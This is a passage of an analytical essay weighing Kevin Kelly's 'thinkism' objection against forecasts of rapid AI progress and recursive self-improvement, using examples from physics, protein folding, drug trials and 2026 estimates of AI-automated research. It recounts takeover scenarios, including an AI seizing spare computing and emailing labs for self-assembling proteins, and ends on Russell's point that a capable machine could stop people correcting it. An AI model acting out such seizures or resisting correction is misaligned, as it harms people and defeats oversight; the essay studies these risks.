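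In 2008 Kelly criticized a scenario from the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In it, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold in a few more hours. It emails rush orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which, when mixed together, assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly also picked out a sentence in which the Institute supposed that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it".

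### What reading can and can't supply

On The Technium, Kelly argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body works by reading everything scientists have published and thinking about it, because nobody has collected the necessary data. Experiments to collect it give contradictory results that require more experiments, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Even if physicists studying subatomic particles were a thousand times smarter, Kelly writes, without a collider "they will know nothing new".

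The history of the Higgs boson mostly supports Kelly. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, and nobody knew whether it existed until experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found it in 2012. But "nothing new" is too strong, because the theorists had told the experimenters what to look for.

Kelly also underrates reading. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, while another reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment based only on his reading. Testing the idea required patients and months of waiting, and in 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil helped some of them.

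### Discoveries that came late

Anissimov, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, argues in *Think Twice* that people have often had everything they needed for a discovery but failed to make it. These are his main examples.

| Invention | What people already had | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloon, 1783 | Suitable materials in ancient Egypt, Greece and Rome | Well over 1,000 years |
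| Smallpox vaccine, 1796 | Inoculation, in an Indian text of the eighth century | 1,000 years |
| Microscopes that could show cells, 1665 | An Assyrian lens about 2,700 years old | 2,300 years |
| Medieval machines with complex gears | The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device with about 30 bronze gears, from around 100 BC | 1,400 years |

Anissimov gives the delay for vaccination as 2,550 years, but only because he also dates the Indian text to 750 BC.

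Intelligence may not have been what was missing in these cases. A useful microscope requires clear glass and skilled grinding, and a balloon requires a lot of light, cheap cloth. Anissimov himself concedes that ancient Greece may have been too small or unstable to keep making complex gears. Most of these inventions also required people to build things and test them.

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more recent example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took them another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general.

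Those 25 years weren't all wasted. In 2005 three teams searched databases and reported that odd stretches of bacterial DNA matched the DNA of viruses. In 2007 researchers exposed bacteria to viruses and showed that these stretches made the bacteria immune. In 2012 biochemists showed that they could direct the system's cutting enzyme to a target of their choice. A cleverer reader might have found the match sooner, but the other two results came from laboratory work.

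### How much can a mind learn from a falling apple?

Anissimov also argues that a better mind would need less data. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only 6 by 7 pixels. With 16 possible shades per pixel, the picture held 168 bits of information. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits. The same picture couldn't have taught his face to someone who had never seen it.

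Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a much bolder claim in his May 2008 parable *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average human IQ is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in code at one bit per second. The first message is 4,194,304 bits long and takes about seven weeks to arrive. It is a single frame of a film from a universe with different physics. Further frames arrive ten years apart, and by the third frame, scientists have a good theory of how that universe works.

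The senders turn out to be rather stupid, slow-thinking aliens, and our universe is almost certainly a simulation on a computer in theirs. Humans get onto the aliens' internet, solve their version of protein folding and trick one of them into mixing some vials that arrive in the post. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans are living about 60 billion times faster.

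Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He thinks a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit to what data can show, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But four million halvings would rule out a great deal, and he warns against assuming that the limit is low.

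Even in this story, thinking alone isn't enough. After the first frame, many scientists believe for ten years that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules, until the second frame proves them wrong. The third leads to a major revision of the better theory. Later the humans read the aliens' physics papers and use the aliens' laboratories.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal accepts that a few frames might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall. After that, each extra frame adds less. The theory of gravity is much harder to get, because Newton's law says that the apples attract each other too, with a force of

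F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The gravitational attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard. In ten seconds, each apple would move towards the other by 1.3 nanometres, which no webcam could detect. titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic slip, but the conclusion is the same. The video would show two apples falling side by side with no sign of attraction, which looks like evidence against Newton.

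Distinguishing Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's takes far better instruments. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, just over a hundredth of a degree, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. titotal then reveals that the apple and the grass in the post's pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory.

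A reader replied that general relativity predicts approximately the same result as Newton's formula, so observing that result wouldn't favour either theory, and that a superintelligence might find Einstein's theory at least as simple. titotal answered that Newton's takes fewer symbols to write and is far easier to compute. The reader didn't think ease of computing mattered, since physicists consider the theory of quarks very elegant even though nobody can solve its equations in general.

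Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible if taken literally. He wrote that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", while titotal tested a stronger reading. Titotal mentions the alternative that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, which is close to the idea that started Einstein on the theory in 1907. A mind could perhaps reach that idea with a webcam, but nobody has direct evidence for this. When someone cited a program that had found physical laws in data, a commenter who was apparently Yudkowsky called it "95% rigged demo" in *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*.

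Kelly's objection is about knowing that a theory is true, which is different from thinking of it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's law, but Einstein didn't explain why until 1915. A better mind might have saved most of that time, but it would still have needed the astronomers' measurements. Similarly, titotal concludes that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did from the same information, but not without the experiments.

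### Faster experiments, and fewer of them

Kelly writes as though the amount of experimenting were fixed. Anissimov lists four ways in which a superintelligence could reduce the time it takes:

- Run each experiment faster, for instance with a chemical network that imitates a cell's processes but works more quickly.
- Run it more efficiently, with better sensors and less material, so that ten cells are enough where an experimenter once needed a million.
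- Run many experiments in parallel. He cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.
- Choose better experiments, so that ten are enough where a lesser mind would need a thousand.

Kelly had predicted some of this himself. In *Speculations on the Future of the Scientific Method* (2006), he expected researchers to make and test every possible variety of a ceramic, and to adjust large experiments while they were still running. He also imagined recording the health of a hundred thousand people for 20 years and deciding only afterwards what to study. That idea counts against thinkism being a complete fallacy, because once the records exist, researchers can complete a 20-year experiment by thinking about the data, without waiting any longer.

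To see how much each kind of improvement could achieve, suppose a project takes ten years, four of thinking and six of experiments. The experiments come in ten equal rounds of about seven months, and each round depends on the one before.

| | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4 years | 10 rounds, 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 10 rounds, 6 years | 6 years | 1.7 |
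| Instant thinking and fewer rounds | 0 | 4 rounds, 2.4 years | 2.4 years | 4.2 |
| Instant thinking, fewer rounds, each half as long | 0 | 4 rounds, 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 8.3 |

Kelly's argument works well against a machine that only thinks faster, since even an infinitely fast one would save just four years. But planning experiments is also thinking, and a machine that planned well enough to need only four rounds of experiments would save another 3.6 years. The disagreement therefore depends on how many rounds better thinking can remove, and neither Kelly nor Anissimov has a way to estimate that.

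Running experiments in parallel can remove rounds too, but the number of experiments needed rises quickly. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, and the result decides which experiment comes next. To do three rounds at once, researchers would need to run the first experiment, both possible second ones and all four possible third ones, seven in total. Doing all ten rounds at once would take 1,023 experiments, which a robotic laboratory might manage. If each experiment had ten possible results, doing so would take more than a billion experiments.

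Anissimov cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up. He thinks innovation went three or four times as fast then as before, and he credits higher spending, more and harder-working scientists, and the effect of gathering brilliant people together, all of which an AI could imitate with copies of itself. The figure is his own impression, as he more or less admits. The Manhattan Project also needed factories, uranium and plutonium, which copies can't provide and which accounted for more than 90 per cent of its cost.

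Kaura concedes more to Kelly on this point. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura writes that the physical world is slow and that getting and refining raw materials could be the main thing holding back a young AI. But Kaura argues that people will connect the AI to the world and give it the data it needs, because they want it to solve their problems. Kaura adds that even if thinking and talking only let the AI persuade people to help it, that may be enough.

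Kaura is probably right, and OpenAI has already connected a model to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, reports that after six rounds of experiments on making proteins outside living cells, the model beat the previous best result by 40 per cent. Sequoia attributes this to the ability to run experiments day and night and share data between them, not to superior intelligence. The account comes from Ginkgo, which has an interest in that explanation because it sells automated laboratory work. Kelly could accept all this, since he also wrote that useful AIs would have to be "embodied in the world". Giving an AI instruments answers the objection that it could learn only from books, but it doesn't make cells grow faster.

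### Can simulations replace the laboratory?

Anissimov imagines minds running millions of times faster than ours inside a computer. Once they could simulate a physical process with little enough computation, they could study it at the same speed. They would look for rules of thumb in the results so that they wouldn't need to simulate every atom again. He accepts that they would still need physical experiments to check their models.

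In 2008 Kelly said only that researchers must test simulations in calendar time. In 2017 he added a passage that bears directly on Anissimov's argument, though he doesn't mention Anissimov. Kelly argues that simulations can run faster than the things they represent only because they "leave something out". As engineers add the missing detail, the simulation slows down, and a complete simulation of a human body would run more slowly than the body.

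Kelly is right about molecules. In a day of computing, the fastest special-purpose computers can simulate very roughly 100 microseconds of a protein's motion in water, atom by atom. That is about 860 million times slower than reality, and even these simulations leave out most of the quantum physics.

But a calculation can often leave things out without harm. Astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead in seconds because they can ignore almost everything about the Moon except its mass, size and motion. Kelly is right that everything real makes a difference "to some extent", but for many questions the difference is too small to matter. It is reasonable to hope for Anissimov's rules of thumb wherever somebody knows what to ignore.

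Biologists mostly don't yet know enough about cells to simulate them well. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, more than a hundred scientists are working on a "virtual cell" that would let researchers do biology on computers, but they can't build it by computation alone. Biologists still have to test whether a gene from a small plant called *Arabidopsis* will produce a working protein in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, because they can't reliably predict it. So good simulations of cancer and ageing, the problems Kelly chose, will have to come after a lot of experiments.

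### What would limit a country of geniuses?

Amodei takes Kelly's question further by trying to put a number on the answer. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks how much each addition to intelligence would help, just as an economist might ask what an air force gains from extra pilots when it has run out of planes. He names five things that could hold the geniuses back:

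- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and hardware
- a lack of data
- chaos and complexity, which make some things unpredictable
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the duty not to harm people
- the laws of physics

The first two are Kelly's objections, and Amodei uses the same examples of cells and particle accelerators. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of the limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on animals.

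He estimates that such an AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on them at the same time. He is open to even more progress over the same 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of getting a century's worth in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time.

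Amodei offers this as a guess, and he runs a company that sells AI. The evidence about repeated success is also weaker than it looks, because scientists who make one big discovery get more money, better equipment and first choice of students. A tenfold speed-up would finish the ten-year project above in one year. Even if thinking were instant and the project needed only four rounds, each round would have to take three months instead of seven. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much better experiments as well as much faster thought.

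### Mathematics, proteins and drugs

Kelly took his examples from medicine and physics, but thinkism is close to true in mathematics, because a proof doesn't need an experiment. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and scored as well as a silver medallist. AlphaProof was trained on millions of problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so it could test its answers without any help from the outside world. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

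The two DeepMind systems solved one Mathematical Olympiad problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, and they solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. But those two problems required better ideas or more computing rather than slow experiments, so the limits Kelly described didn't apply.

Protein structure is the most interesting test, because the scenario Kelly mocked in 2008 had an AI solve protein folding in a few hours. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won the 2020 prediction contest, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Singularity University's *The Singularity Monthly* reports that scientists used to spend years or decades working out a structure in the laboratory, while AlphaFold needed minutes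 or hours. It soon produced models of more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It learned to do this from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment since the 1970s, and from huge databases of protein sequences. By a common estimate, each structure cost about $100,000, so the collection would cost around $17 billion to replace. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind then trained the network in about 11 days.

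AlphaFold therefore supports both sides. It depended on half a century of slow laboratory work, as Kelly would have expected. But by 2020 the results of that work were freely available online to every research group in the contest, and AlphaFold won because its method was better. The scenario's imaginary AI could have downloaded the same data. Kelly was wrong to treat this as a problem that no amount of thinking about existing results could solve.

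However, AlphaFold solved only part of what the scenario required. It predicts the shape of a given protein, while the imaginary AI had to design new proteins that would assemble themselves into a working machine on the first attempt. Protein design has also made great progress, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for design and structure prediction (Manyika 2026, *Introductory Notes*). But designers still have to make and test their proteins.

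In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues, who worked with Baker, used an AI system called RFdiffusion to design proteins that stick to chosen targets. About 19 per cent of the designs they tested worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of an earlier method. If each design has an independent 19 per cent chance of working, 15 designs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At a hundredth of that rate, it would take nearly 1,600. This is Anissimov's fourth method, better-chosen experiments, and it works very well, but it isn't the same as getting a whole machine right the first time.

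Drug development fits Kelly's argument best. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade body, found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trials to approval. Only 7.9 per cent of the drugs that entered trials were approved. Discovery and animal testing come before the trials and typically take several more years. If they take five years, an AI that did them instantly would make the whole process about 1.5 times as fast.

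Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, gives an idea of what AI has changed so far. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months, by early 2021. The results of its first trial for effectiveness did not appear until June 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller, and the drug still needed bigger trials.

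In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed trial results for AI-discovered drugs. Of the 24 that had completed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI had become better at designing safe molecules than at understanding disease.

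Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, thanks to years of earlier research on related viruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, and instant thinking would have brought that date forward by only two days.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group of a trial is

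n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect, measured against the normal variation between patients. If the effect is a fifth of that variation, each group needs about 400 people. If the effect is as large as the variation, 16 are enough. So a more intelligent drug designer really could make trials smaller and quicker to fill. He thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works very well.

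That helps less with Kelly's other example, longevity. To find out whether a drug lets people live 20 years longer, researchers have to wait, even if they need only a few people. Amodei hopes for reliable early signs of ageing, in the blood or elsewhere, that would give an answer sooner. But researchers would have to show that people with better signs live longer, which would also take decades unless old records already contain the evidence.

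### Did anyone believe in thinkism?

Kelly defines thinkism as the belief that *only* a lack of intelligence holds progress back, but it is hard to find anyone who held exactly that view. In the Singularity Institute's scenario, the AI still had to order proteins and wait two days for a courier. The humans in Yudkowsky's story used alien laboratories. Anissimov wrote that experiments were "certainly necessary".

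Some influential people did believe that experiments would take up very little time, and Kelly had good reasons to doubt it. The Institute imagined a revolution in technology after a single batch of orders to laboratories and no failed attempts, and its remark about humans thinking for hundreds of years implied that progress depended mainly on thought. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the word expected machines to run our mental "what if" experiments much faster, and thought the old rules might vanish "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Kurzweil forecast in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that this century would bring "more like 20,000 years of progress", an average of 200 times the old rate.

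More recent forecasts have mostly moved towards Kelly's view. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, the same tenfold speed-up Amodei expects in biology. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still expect much of a superintelligence's power to come from new technology. But *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, says it is hard to predict in general what AI would invent.

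Kelly accepts a significant speed-up and his critics accept that experiments are needed, so they disagree mainly about the size of the speed-up. Kelly gives no figure. "Significantly accelerated" could mean twice as fast or ten times as fast, and at ten times, the 21st century's medical progress would arrive before most of today's children finished school. A reader in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, thought Amodei was too cautious and didn't see how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks he described.

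Nobody can rule out that thinking alone could speed up discovery, but results so far differ by field. AI has saved years in mathematics, where only an idea was missing, and in protein structure, where scientists had already done the experiments. In medicine it has shortened the thinking, but most of the time is spent on other things.

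## Can AI think its way to better AI?

Kelly ends the section under his fifth heading by applying the argument about experiments to intelligence itself. On The Technium, he describes a "common trope" in which an AI smarter than humans thinks hard and invents one smarter than itself, which does the same, until AI's power explodes. He replies that nobody has evidence that "merely thinking about intelligence" can create new levels of it. In his view, inventing successful new kinds of mind also takes experiments, data, trial and error, and "weird lines of questioning".

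Kelly treats self-improvement as possible. His list of possible minds includes one that can imagine a greater mind but can't make it, one that can make a greater mind "but no more", and one that starts an unending series of greater minds. He argues that AI research needs more than intelligence, so a smarter AI wouldn't suddenly produce a still smarter one. Research does need more than intelligence, but his conclusion follows only if the other things it needs are slow or scarce, and he doesn't discuss whether they are.

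### Experiments without cells

Most experiments on AI are computations, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, as a biologist does. They change a program or its training data, train a model and test it. Faster chips give them an answer sooner, and more chips let them try many changes at once. AlphaGo Zero, for example, got all its experience of Go inside computers.

Processors, training time and money still limit this work. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a minority of that went on the final training of released models. The nearest equivalent to Kelly's particle collider is a data centre, which can take years to build. An AI that is learning how customers behave or whether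 a drug works also has to wait for results from the outside world.

But AI research has an advantage over particle physics, where discovering a particle doesn't make the next collision easier to run. When AI researchers discover a more efficient way to train models, their next experiment needs less compute. AI could therefore speed up AI research even if nobody built another chip.

### Chiang's argument from IQ

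The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against AI self-improvement in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay in The New Yorker. Hoel quotes part of it on The Intrinsic Perspective. Chiang writes that many people have IQs of 130 and a few have 160, but none of them has been able to raise a person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than raising it beyond their own. They can't make animals more intelligent either.

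Hoel agrees with Chiang that people have exaggerated the danger, but he calls Chiang's argument relatively simplistic and doesn't "really buy" it. He doesn't say exactly why, but he says IQ tests are useless for rating the kind of superintelligence Bostrom worries about, and Chiang relies on IQ as his measure.

A better objection is that AI developers can make a thousand copies of a model, try a different change in each and keep the best, which nobody can do with a brain. Chiang's factual claim is also too strong, since an extra year of schooling seems to raise IQ by one to five points. His argument shows that intelligence isn't enough to improve a mind you can't alter, which is close to what Kelly said.

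Chiang's other main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine and can make those instructions run faster. A compiler that translates its own code may become faster, but it will still produce the same instructions, so running it on itself again achieves nothing. Self-improvement can therefore stop after one step. But an AI doing research could look for a new procedure instead of repeating a fixed one.

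### How much does capability grow?

In his 2017 reply to Chollet on the MIRI site, Yudkowsky says he coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for an AI that would start such a loop. By 2017 he preferred to ask about "capability gain", meaning how a thinking system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. Self-improvement was only one part of that question. Go programs had just improved very quickly without anything he would call a seed AI.

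Chollet had argued that a mind needs experience of its environment before it can solve problems there. Yudkowsky agreed that it needs some, but pointed out that this doesn't mean it needs a lot, or that getting it takes three decades rather than three days. Kelly likewise shows that trial and error is necessary, but not that it takes long.

Yudkowsky also guessed at the size of the effect. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had no faster computers, they would have to run smaller experiments, so he thought progress might be only 50 times as fast. He thought that giving ordinary researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. He had no data for either figure, but he was right to ask how much extra thinking helps when the supply of experiments stays the same.

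Chollet also thought that only civilisation as a whole could build better minds. Yudkowsky replied by citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online. If human minds combine that badly, a machine might outdo all the world's AI researchers with far less processing power than they have in total. One chess game is weak evidence, because AI researchers can divide up their work in ways that people choosing a single move can't.

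The people who replied to Kelly's own essay between 2017 and 2019 said much less about this. Felten and Russell both concentrated on the first counter-claim. Kaura came closest to addressing the question, remarking that lasting improvement would presumably need more hardware. The useful work on Kelly's point came later, from people who weren't replying to him.

### When does the loop speed up?

Much of that work uses a simple model from the economics of research. *Software efficiency* is the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

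Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers can run on them. But people and machines tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers to do the work, it takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r is 2, there is 1.41 times as much work, and the next doubling takes only 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, there is four times as much work, and the next doubling takes twice as long. This is what happens in each case if the first doubling takes six months:

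| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.2 | 5.3 | 6 | 7.1 | 12 |
| Third | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6 | 8.5 | 24 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6 | 10.1 | 48 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6 | 12.0 | 96 |
| **Total** | **16.9** | **24.1** | **30** | **43.7** | **186** |

Research accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If r is 2, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 20 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall as the good ideas ran out. If r is below 1, progress would continue, and replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones could cause a big jump before the slowdown.

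Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has made the best-known estimate of r. He started from Epoch AI's figure of about 1.4 for image-recognition software. He raised it because better software would make the AIs doing the research more capable as well as more numerous, and lowered it because the supply of computing for experiments would stop growing. His central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that fully automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would fit in more than ten.

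That range includes both acceleration and slowdown, and it depends on adjustments that nobody can check well. Epoch AI's estimate for the chess program Stockfish was only about 0.8. The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 also takes a while to show. In the table, five doublings take under four years at 0.8 and two years at 1.2.

### Are there enough chips for the experiments?

The table treats research effort as if it were all thinking. A formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 post by an AI safety group, includes experiments as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as

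software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Ten times as much labour on the same chips would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. Yudkowsky's guesses from 2017 fit the same kind of formula, with exponents of about 0.57 for researchers and at most 0.23 for processors. His exponent for researchers was very close to the recent one, but he thought faster chips would help much less.

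Fixed computing also makes acceleration harder. If the figure of 1.4 for image recognition comes from a period when researchers and computing grew together, r for labour alone would be 0.55 × 1.4, or 0.77, and automated research would slow down. Davidson's estimate is above 1 only because he adjusts it upward for more capable researchers.

A formula of this kind also assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If a project spends half its time on experiments that the researchers can't change, even instant thinking will only double its speed. But if they can redesign the work to rely less on experiments, then under a formula with exponents of 0.5, AI that thinks a hundred times faster will make the project ten times as fast.

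In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing in AI research. In their basic model, it could do so fairly easily. In a second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the biggest AI systems, labour could hardly replace computing at all. The data therefore support either side, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models.

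Davidson thinks they often can, and that better researchers would choose better experiments and stop bad ones early. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued the opposite for Epoch AI in 2025, saying that progress in AI depends so much on computing and data that automating the researchers wouldn't be enough for an explosion. Their argument is a more exact version of Kelly's, in which the limit is a shortage of chips rather than the slow metabolism of a cell.

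### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

Anthropic's own models made the estimate by rating how much AI did, on a scale based on work by Epoch AI. Epoch divided the research of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch called this a first attempt and asked for corrections. A stricter definition of AI leading the work would give a lower percentage. The rise since February is more informative than the level, provided the models applied the same standard throughout.

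Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be bigger, because people also use Claude for the work they lead, or smaller, if they spend a lot of time checking the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become a bottleneck.

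Claude is better at carrying out research than at deciding what to study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic says Claude matches skilled people at running well-specified experiments but still has large gaps in its judgement about goals.

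That gap may be closing. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude's choice was at least as good 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The comparison covered only difficult points, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general. But choosing what to try next is a large part of the trial and error that Kelly said inventing minds would need, and AI now does some of it.

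### Has AI research sped up?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, the non-profit that developed the time horizon measure. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

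The doubling is uncertain. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. It is also weak evidence about messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

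Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if the doubling is real. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's overall capability depends on both software and the computing used to train it. If each contributes half of normal progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the software speedup. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.

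Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. That agreement is weak evidence, since people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent.

Redwood Research guessed that a fivefold speed-up of labour would double overall progress, while Anthropic had earlier implied that doubling it would take a speed-up of about fortyfold. On all these estimates, waiting for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas cancel out most of the benefit of the extra thinking. Kelly was right that intelligence is only one factor in making better AI. But doubling a company's progress is still a large gain, and Cotra warns that if faster progress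 causes further acceleration, simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration lower, at less than half, because a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* computing as the explanation, but computing for experiments is a separate input. By Redwood's formula, making software progress 2.7 times as fast takes six times as much labour on the same chips, but only 3.4 times as much if the company also doubles its computing for experiments. Tadepalli concludes that limiting research computing would be an effective way to regulate AI, which makes sense only if experiments are a bottleneck.

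If Tadepalli is right, the loop at Anthropic includes buying hardware, and it will slow down if money or chips run short. In that case, Anthropic's record doesn't test whether AI can keep speeding up research on a fixed set of chips. Anthropic hadn't reached full self-improvement by June 2026, and according to The Decoder, the company describes it as a scenario in which computing power still limits the pace but nothing else does.

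Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has so far observed no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding counts more than any other against Kelly, who expected the need for experiments to limit the pace of progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind it.

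## If the five assumptions fail, does the case for AI risk fail too?

The five assumptions Kelly attacks are about how capable machines will become and how quickly. He mentions the machines' aims in only one clause, near the end of the essay. Aims matter because an AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous only if it, or something it helps to build, does things people don't want. The usual argument for AI risk is largely about aims, so it may not need the five assumptions.

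### How the argument works

Russell starts from what he calls the "standard model" of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it looks for the best way to achieve it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave something out. If the machine is weak, its owners notice the damage this causes and correct it. A machine that outdid people at planning, persuasion and engineering could do damage worldwide and stop them from correcting it.

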